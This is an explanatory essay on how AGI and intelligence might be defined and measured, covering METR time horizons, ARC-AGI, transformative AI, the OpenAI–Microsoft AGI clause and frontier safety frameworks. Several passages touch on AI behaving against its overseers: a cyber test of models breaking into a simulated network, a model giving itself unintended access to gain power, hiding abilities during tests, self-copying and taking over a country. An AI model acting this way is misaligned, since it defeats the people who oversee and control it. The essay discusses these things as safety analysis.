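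METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, whereas from 2019 to 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year. These results count against Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that models without human-like memory would fail at such long tasks, unless the newer models have acquired that kind of memory.

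The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and the November update added much longer tasks.

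METR's time horizons also depend on which people are used for comparison. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The main exception might arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

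Equal multiples of human time also differ in how much difficulty they add. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon that doubles steadily does not necessarily mean that ability is improving steadily.

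The biggest limitation is the kind of work METR measures. Most of its original tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. Its human times reflect how long a new employee or freelancer would take, not someone who already knows the project. A system with a one-week horizon is therefore not a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense, which requires outperforming most experts at most cognitive tasks.

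The November update included tasks that require more judgment, and models did worse on them. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap was predictable, since METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. A gap this large is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a forecast of what AI can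 do in an ordinary office.

Even so, the measure suits some safety purposes well. The trigger that Sarma and colleagues proposed, AI completing several-week software projects on its own, is nearly a time horizon. But a planner would have trouble using a 40-hour threshold when the estimate for one model could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

### Which people, tasks and tools

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues compare it with a sample of high-school graduates. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same system. For example, a model might outperform 99% of high-school graduates on a test of medical knowledge and still do worse than most doctors. Burnell and colleagues would call this performance exceptional, while Morris and colleagues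 might not even call it Competent.

The choice of tasks is just as important. Morris and colleagues leave open the list of tasks, how many a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also have gaps. METR (2026) acknowledged that revising its tasks in January had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and stressed the importance of defining which tasks a measure covers.

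Morris and colleagues reply that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system kept passing as testers searched for failures, the remaining gaps would eventually be too unusual to matter in practice. One ordinary task that people can do and the system can't would challenge a claim that it had reached a given level.

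That is a reasonable way to do science, but it is riskier in a law or contract. Aguilera Briones objects that Morris and colleagues set no procedure for revising the levels or tests, and that these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. A company could then influence whether its own model counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues partly address this by asking independent third parties to audit the tasks and results.

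Tools also complicate testing. If a model can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. But testing it without tools may reveal little about what it can do in practice, and companies often don't disclose enough for outsiders to separate a model from its tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools. They accept the odd consequence that giving a system a calculator makes it more intelligent.

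Morris and colleagues think that whether to compare an AI with people who have tools may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. Safety researchers could apply the same principle to misuse by testing a model with the tools an attacker would have.

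### Danger before human level

A system may be dangerous well before it matches people in every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" could attack critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI" could carry out the entire AI research process without human help. None of these definitions requires a system to be good at recognizing music or remembering yesterday's conversation.

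Morris and colleagues try to relate their levels to risk. They expect misuse by people to be the main problem below Expert AGI, job losses to become important at Expert AGI, and the most extreme risks to appear mainly at Exceptional AGI and above. This is a plausible rough guide, but a system's general level depends on its performance across most tasks, so an Emerging AGI could still be exceptional at hacking. They recognize that a system's abilities can be uneven and want developers to document this.

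They also lean towards including dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in any AGI benchmark, because most of these skills have good uses too. But a public test could help malicious developers train models to be better at these skills. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of what a system tends to do, including how readily it takes risks, as well as trials in the setting where people will use it.

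With these additions, comparison with human abilities can be one part of a safety assessment, but it can't establish that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, in which a developer uses tests of dangerous capabilities to show that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. A low AGI score can't support that argument, because the model may have lost points on abilities it wouldn't need in order to cause harm.

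## Defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns

Comparing a machine with skilled adults shows how well it performs, but not how it acquired its skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and treats skill itself as only the product. A strong human chess player must have learned the game using a general ability that would also help with other things. The same inference does not hold for Deep Blue, because its engineers figured out how a computer could win.

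Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like without making it any better at handling new problems. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply more training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right response, then handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. The program barely generalizes, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game.

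OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could play only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

### Dividing by knowledge and experience

Chollet's formula rewards skill but charges for what went into it. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

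value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The score is the average over a chosen set of tasks, and "value" is how much the people doing the measuring care about each one. The last three terms all refer to the shortest program that would do the task well enough:

- Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by the length of that program. If a slow learner needs to see something again, it counts again, but repetition after the system has learned it is free.
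- Generalization difficulty, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of that program still missing after accounting for what the system started with and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates the last idea with numbers that a program must label true or false. In training, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. Legg and Hutter's weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations, but Chollet argues that the simplest rule for past cases may discard information that a system needs later.

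To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose three programs all learn to win 80% of their games against the same opponent, and the value of the task is 1.

| Program | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Preprogrammed player | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

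The fast learner gets 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, while the slow learner gets 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.2. They play equally well, but by this definition the fast learner is four times as intelligent on this task. The preprogrammed player scores zero because it had nothing left to work out.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real system, because the formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses the lengths of shortest programs (Kolmogorov complexities), which are uncomputable. Chollet offers his formula as a guide to designing tests and thinks it could be approximated.

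Chollet also ties intelligence to a particular range of tasks, and rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale for all agents. He argues that even human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few cities, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore recommends measuring machines against people on tasks that matter to people. This makes the measure easier to apply, but evaluators could overlook a machine whose strengths lie in other tasks.

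### Learning with too little time and knowledge

Wang also puts learning first, defining intelligence as a system's ability to adapt when it has too little knowledge, time or computing power to solve its problems perfectly. He says this requires a system to be finite, which means it has to manage its own memory and processing power. It must work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment and answers losing value over time. It must also be open to tasks and information its designers didn't foresee, including information that contradicts its existing knowledge.

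By this definition, a program that follows a fixed procedure has no intelligence, however useful it is. Wang accepts that such a program will often be simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. Intelligence is an advantage when the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. A system that adjusts sensibly to its experience is still adapting even if the future differs from that experience and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Safety researchers have a further reason to give success more weight, because the harm a system can do depends on what it can accomplish.

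In 2025, the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett proposed defining AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can adapt as broadly as a human scientist, within limits on energy and computation. This sets a threshold that Wang's definition lacks. A scientist also has to decide which experiments to run, so the comparison implies that an AGI must be able to gather its own data as well as learn from data others have collected.

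These definitions differ in which resources they count. Chollet's formula counts only information, although he says others could add terms for computation, energy or the risks a system takes while learning. A machine that learned a game from ten examples, using a year of computation on each, could score very well on his formula but would be much less impressive by Wang's or Bennett's definition.

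### From colored grids to unfamiliar games

Along with his formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to produce the second with every cell correct.

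Chollet chose this design to control the terms of his formula. The tasks avoid words and learned symbols, and they require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience. Every task follows a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

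The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, introduced a second version in March 2025 that kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order. People take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. A third version followed in March 2026.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
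| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Competition entry using test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.0% |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |

The 2020 winner searched through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best 2024 entries used test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from each task's examples during the test. The o3 figures come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which reports that scores below 5% on the second version of the benchmark are mostly noise.

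These results support Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models improved on many other tests as they grew, but still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 unless they could reason or adapt during the test. A model can have extensive knowledge and still do poorly at this kind of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that language models scored above 90% in many categories of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2.

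The third version was the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

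The score measures learning efficiency by counting actions. For each level a system completes, the examiners divide the number of actions a fairly typical successful person needed by the number the system used, then square the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25% on the level. Later levels count for more.

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The scores are this low because the models failed to finish most of the levels, not because the scoring is harsh. Examiners stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as the median person on a level, so any level it finishes is worth roughly 4% or more, and a system that finished most of them would have scored above 1%.

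The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so an average person might not finish them all. Even so, the gap between people and models was very large in March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but less with the standard one, according to Foundation results quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

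### What rapid progress on the tests means

Models could have improved this quickly because they became better learners, or because their developers trained them on many similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the second happened to some extent with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. A developer could ask a model to invent similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few tasks would be unfamiliar to the model. In 2019 Chollet tried to choose tasks that were hard to generate artificially, but models later became able to generate them.

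As evidence, the Foundation cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The tasks represent colors as numbers, and the model used the right color names in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned ARC or told it which number stood for which color. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC tasks. But many of those tasks are public, and knowing the color code doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice.

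An experiment with ARC-AGI-3 shows more directly how people can supply a skill the model lacks. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, software that surrounds a model and helps it use tools or follow a strategy. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with and without a harness. The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses, and the games in the private set are deliberately different from the public ones.

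These precautions make ARC-AGI-3 a better test of learning than its predecessors, but its score still doesn't adjust for prior knowledge. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few actions because it had already learned what to look for. The score also leaves out how much a model computes between actions, so it measures one kind of efficiency. It reflects Chollet's definition only if the games are really new to the model.

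Solving a test quickly doesn't refute the definition behind it, just as Deep Blue's victory didn't refute the idea of general intelligence. Chollet's definition even explains how a high score can mislead. But if researchers attribute every success to practice, no result could count as evidence of intelligence. To avoid this, they would have to estimate a model's prior knowledge independently of its score, which is very hard for a model trained on a vast amount of text. The definition is therefore difficult to apply to the systems that matter most for safety.

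*Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a system able to solve the original ARC tasks might still lack other parts of intelligence, or fail at the more complicated problems people face. Chollet thought a good test should predict success in real work. ARC-AGI-1 has done so once, when its scores showed the arrival of reasoning models such as o3, which the Foundation credits with making coding agents much more useful.

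### The dispute with Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter think that including limited resources in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they used so much computation.

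Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or implied. He adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, which is essentially how AIXI works. He may be right about ordinary usage, but a machine that could check every possibility in a second would still be extraordinarily capable.

Legg and Hutter are much closer to Chollet on learning from experience, since fast learners already score higher on their measure. Discussing whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, they argue that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually might only require trying everything. They place intelligence somewhere between the two, in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

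The remaining disagreement is about built-in knowledge. In the Two Coins Game, an agent that starts out knowing the coins are biased will outscore one that has to discover it. Universal intelligence counts the first agent's full score, whereas Chollet's formula gives less credit for results that depend on prior knowledge. This difference matters a great deal in a test with a few hundred tasks, but less across every computable environment, because engineers couldn't realistically build in the answers to so many problems. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against the way people test for intelligence than against the broad definition.

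It may be best to measure ability and learning efficiency separately. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes what a system can do at a given time from how well it moves on to new kinds of task, and says that a highly intelligent system can learn inefficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. Using two measures would also avoid an awkward result of Chollet's formula, which is that a program could become less intelligent because its developers gave it useful knowledge.

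### Whether wasteful learners are safer

For deciding whether a system is dangerous now, "achieving goals across many environments" is the better definition because it measures what the system can do. A slow learner that attacks a power station does as much damage as a fast learner with the same skill. Its developers pay for the inefficient training only once and can then run many copies. Under Chollet's formula, a program that started with all the knowledge it needed for the attack would score zero on that task.

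Learning efficiency matters more when a system needs skills it can't easily practice. An inefficient learner could practice hacking on millions of simulated networks. It would have more trouble learning to take over a country, because there is no accurate simulator and failed attempts would alert people. An efficient learner might need few attempts or none. Defenders might also defeat an inefficient learner by changing their tactics, as members of the public did against OpenAI Five, at least until the learner's developers retrained it.

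Wang draws a more reassuring conclusion from defining intelligence by its principles. He thinks that if people understood those principles well enough to build them into a machine, the machine might surpass them at particular problems but would remain comprehensible. He therefore rules out a superintelligence beyond human understanding. But people can understand how a system works in general without being able to predict or stop it. Deep Blue's engineers understood its search procedure, and Kasparov still lost to it. Developers can also train modern AI systems without first understanding the principles of intelligence.

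Efficient learning also makes safety tests go out of date sooner. A developer might find that a model can't help make a weapon, and then release it to users who can teach it the missing steps with a few documents. If the model needed millions of examples, the test result would stay useful longer, because few users could supply that many. Developers could use a measure of learning efficiency to decide how often to repeat their tests, and whether to let a model keep learning after release.

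## Replacing AGI with effects or specific dangerous capabilities

A developer doesn't have to decide whether a model is intelligent to test whether it would help someone make a weapon. Some people conclude that safety work doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. They would instead track AI's effects on the world, or a list of specific dangers, and some want to drop the term "AGI".

### Transformative AI

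In 2016, Holden Karnofsky led the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that was about to make risks from advanced AI a priority. He needed a definition to help him decide where to give money. He judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply, so he compared AI with the most significant developments in history. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

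He recognized that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version. An AI system counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
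- It is itself the main driver of the change, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI doesn't have to be general. An AI that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it couldn't do most jobs. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems because their risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because there were many possible routes to it, including these systems.

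The definition is useful for identifying high stakes, which a grantmaker needs to do first. It is less useful for identifying what could go wrong, because it covers both an AI that cures most diseases and one that helps a dictator watch everybody.

Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the rough definition, a comparison with past revolutions, misunderstood it. By then, consultants were describing how AI would "transform" business. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that such changes fall far short of an industrial revolution. It adds that existing surveillance technology could make it permanently easier for authoritarian governments to suppress dissent, but that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. The same system might therefore transform one country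 but not another.

The detailed version partly avoids this problem because its first two descriptions concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Fixing the tasks to those of 2016 also helps, because people move to other tasks as machines take over some, so a requirement to outperform people at their current work would keep changing. But the first description still depends on what people will later say about a technology, which nobody can check in advance.

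### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter reserves the term "AGI" for highly autonomous systems that do most of the work people are paid for better than people can, and uses it to trigger a precaution. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has to forecast AGI and judge another project's values to know whether the promise applies, so an outsider would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken it.

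In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) say they think the charter's definition could be very useful to people who care about AI's impact, but that it describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. For example, no AI can fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think society should allow this, and without permission an AI would fail to meet this part of the definition however capable it was.

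One could repair the definition by asking whether a system *would* outperform people if they allowed it to, much as Morris and colleagues rate systems by ability rather than use. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could find this out without putting AI to work almost everywhere, because a laboratory can't reproduce the messiness of real workplaces well enough. Their objection is a good reason to distrust claims that a system could do most jobs, but a weaker reason to ignore tests of particular jobs, since some, such as programming, are much easier to reproduce.

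### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement whose terms depended on AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under the original deal, exclusive rights to the technology would return to OpenAI once it achieved AGI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

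The charter's definition was too loose for this purpose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given its investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The companies hadn't published the agreement, so the figure comes only from The Information's reporting.

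The reported wording refers to the ability to make profits, not profits already made, so the two sides could still have disagreed about how much profit a system could make. This criterion is also a poor guide to danger. A company might earn $100 billion from a harmless shopping assistant and nothing from an unreleased model that could design a pathogen.

Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Futurism's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI when the company released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

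In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Under the terms described in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue through 2032 in any case. The agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI, but as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out, the companies didn't say who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use.

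Reuters put OpenAI's payments at about 20% of its revenue, so for every $10 billion of revenue, a verdict that AGI had arrived would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion. Reuters compared the agreement to early catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of events such as hurricanes in exchange for payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. Catastrophe bonds now tend to use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

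On April 27, 2026, the companies changed the agreement again, as the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) reported that day. The payments now run through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is the natural reading.

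Dates and a cap worked as replacements because both companies wanted predictable payments. A safety precaution has to respond to what a system can do, so it needs a trigger based on measured capabilities instead of a date.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies try to supply such triggers in frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. For its framework, Google DeepMind looks for ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then estimates the minimum ability the model would need. DeepMind doesn't have to decide whether the model is an AGI, although it has used AGI levels to describe the scope of its research.

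The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
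| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

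A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs protection against theft and, before release, adequate safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the protection against theft, since the main worry is what somebody could do with a stolen copy. At Critical, the safeguards have to be in place during development, because the model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had worked out which safeguards would be sufficient.

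These thresholds are easier to connect to precautions than a general score, but they aren't as exact as a wind speed. Someone has to decide what counts as "well-protected" or "highly dangerous", and tests may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It hadn't established that the model had crossed it. Applying the protections anyway seems right when a mistake could be catastrophic.

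### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the kind of test these frameworks need. The institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether models could break into a well-protected network on their own. It says the network had been through a security review and that its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in.

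OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute included for comparison, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The models had some advantages. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The results are strong evidence that the models can break into a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that they could do so while people were trying to stop them.

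OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity. In a blog post about the test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute said its results supported that rating. The test resembles the second half of the 2025 definition, which describes a new attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards, so a Critical rating doesn't rule out public release. The precaution depends on how well those safeguards work, which the institute didn't design its test to measure.

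The result was useful to people who did not care whether the models were AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. Those organizations could not have learned what to prepare for from a rise in an overall AGI score.

### Giving up the term

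*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues, argues that the term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think it creates an illusion of agreement among people who may want different things. They also find at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. A general system might be one that already does many tasks, one that developers could train for any task, or one that copes with data it has never seen. Calling a system "general" lets its developers put off saying which of these they want and why, which the paper calls "generality debt". Vagueness also makes systems harder to test, since engineers normally test a product under its expected operating conditions, and a system meant for everything has no such conditions to test under.

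The paper criticizes universal intelligence for presenting a choice of values as a technical matter. It argues that any account of intelligence depends on which abilities people consider desirable. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better definition might avoid some of these problems, and they credit Morris and colleagues for trying to write one. They still want to drop AGI as a goal because the word now has cultural associations that no careful definition can remove. But their argument is about what AI researchers should aim for. Safety researchers may agree that nobody should aim for AGI and still need to describe what companies are trying to build. Aguirre, for example, defines AGI largely so that the law can restrict it.

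*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes the more political objection that AGI is a vague term that helps executives attract enormous investments and avoid accountability. Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI helped motivate both the American data-center project Stargate and a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker is trying to cover up.

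Asking who benefits from a prediction is reasonable, but the answer doesn't show whether the prediction is true. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words. That description is not very reassuring now that a model trained partly by predicting words can break into a company's network.

The argument most relevant to safety comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb exploded, the Manhattan Project's scientists could be certain they had built it, and it changed the world almost immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan expect no particular level of AI ability to have special significance, and they expect even very capable AI to take decades to spread through the economy. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to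 do anything differently.

They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. An AI might write excellent software, but people decide whether to let it order materials or direct experiments too. They argue that people can supervise AI at any level of capability, and that businesses will have strong incentives to do so.

The Zero Energy test makes this distinction less reassuring. A model that can break into computers can use that capability to gain more power, by giving itself access that nobody meant it to have. People still have some control, since they can limit the model's initial access and monitor networks, but they can't treat a system's power as something they set once, independently of what it can do.

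Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for that possibility. They point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improving AI, so a definition of AGI wouldn't provide the warning. Their proposal here is similar to the frontier safety frameworks, which set thresholds for specific capabilities.

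### Dangers nobody has listed

Someone who thinks safety research needs a general notion of intelligence can object that a list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers someone has already imagined. Ngo worried that systems that generalize might become good at things nobody trained them to do. Nobody may have thought to test for those things either. Companies also disagree about which familiar dangers to track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

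Companies can add to their lists of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework already names others to study, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests or copying itself without permission, and these may later get thresholds. But a company can only add a danger it has noticed, and it may not notice one until a model has already caused harm.

A general measure could give developers a reason to search for dangers that weren't on the list, for example if a new model did much better than its predecessor on many unrelated tests. Testers would still need to think of particular dangers and design tests for them, so the broad definition can support the use of a list but can't replace it.

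The threshold for AI self-improvement partly fills this gap. A system that could do all of AI research might give its successors abilities that nobody had listed, so a warning about this capability also covers some unknown dangers. In a sense, the threshold brings general ability back into the list, because doing all of AI research takes a wide range of skills, from programming to choosing which questions to study.

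### Effects that arrive too late

A different weakness of defining AI by its effects is that the effects may appear too late to guide precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan note that annual economic growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. An observer might need decades to be sure that such a change was happening. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that definitions based on impact work only in retrospect, and see this as another reason not to wait for AGI.

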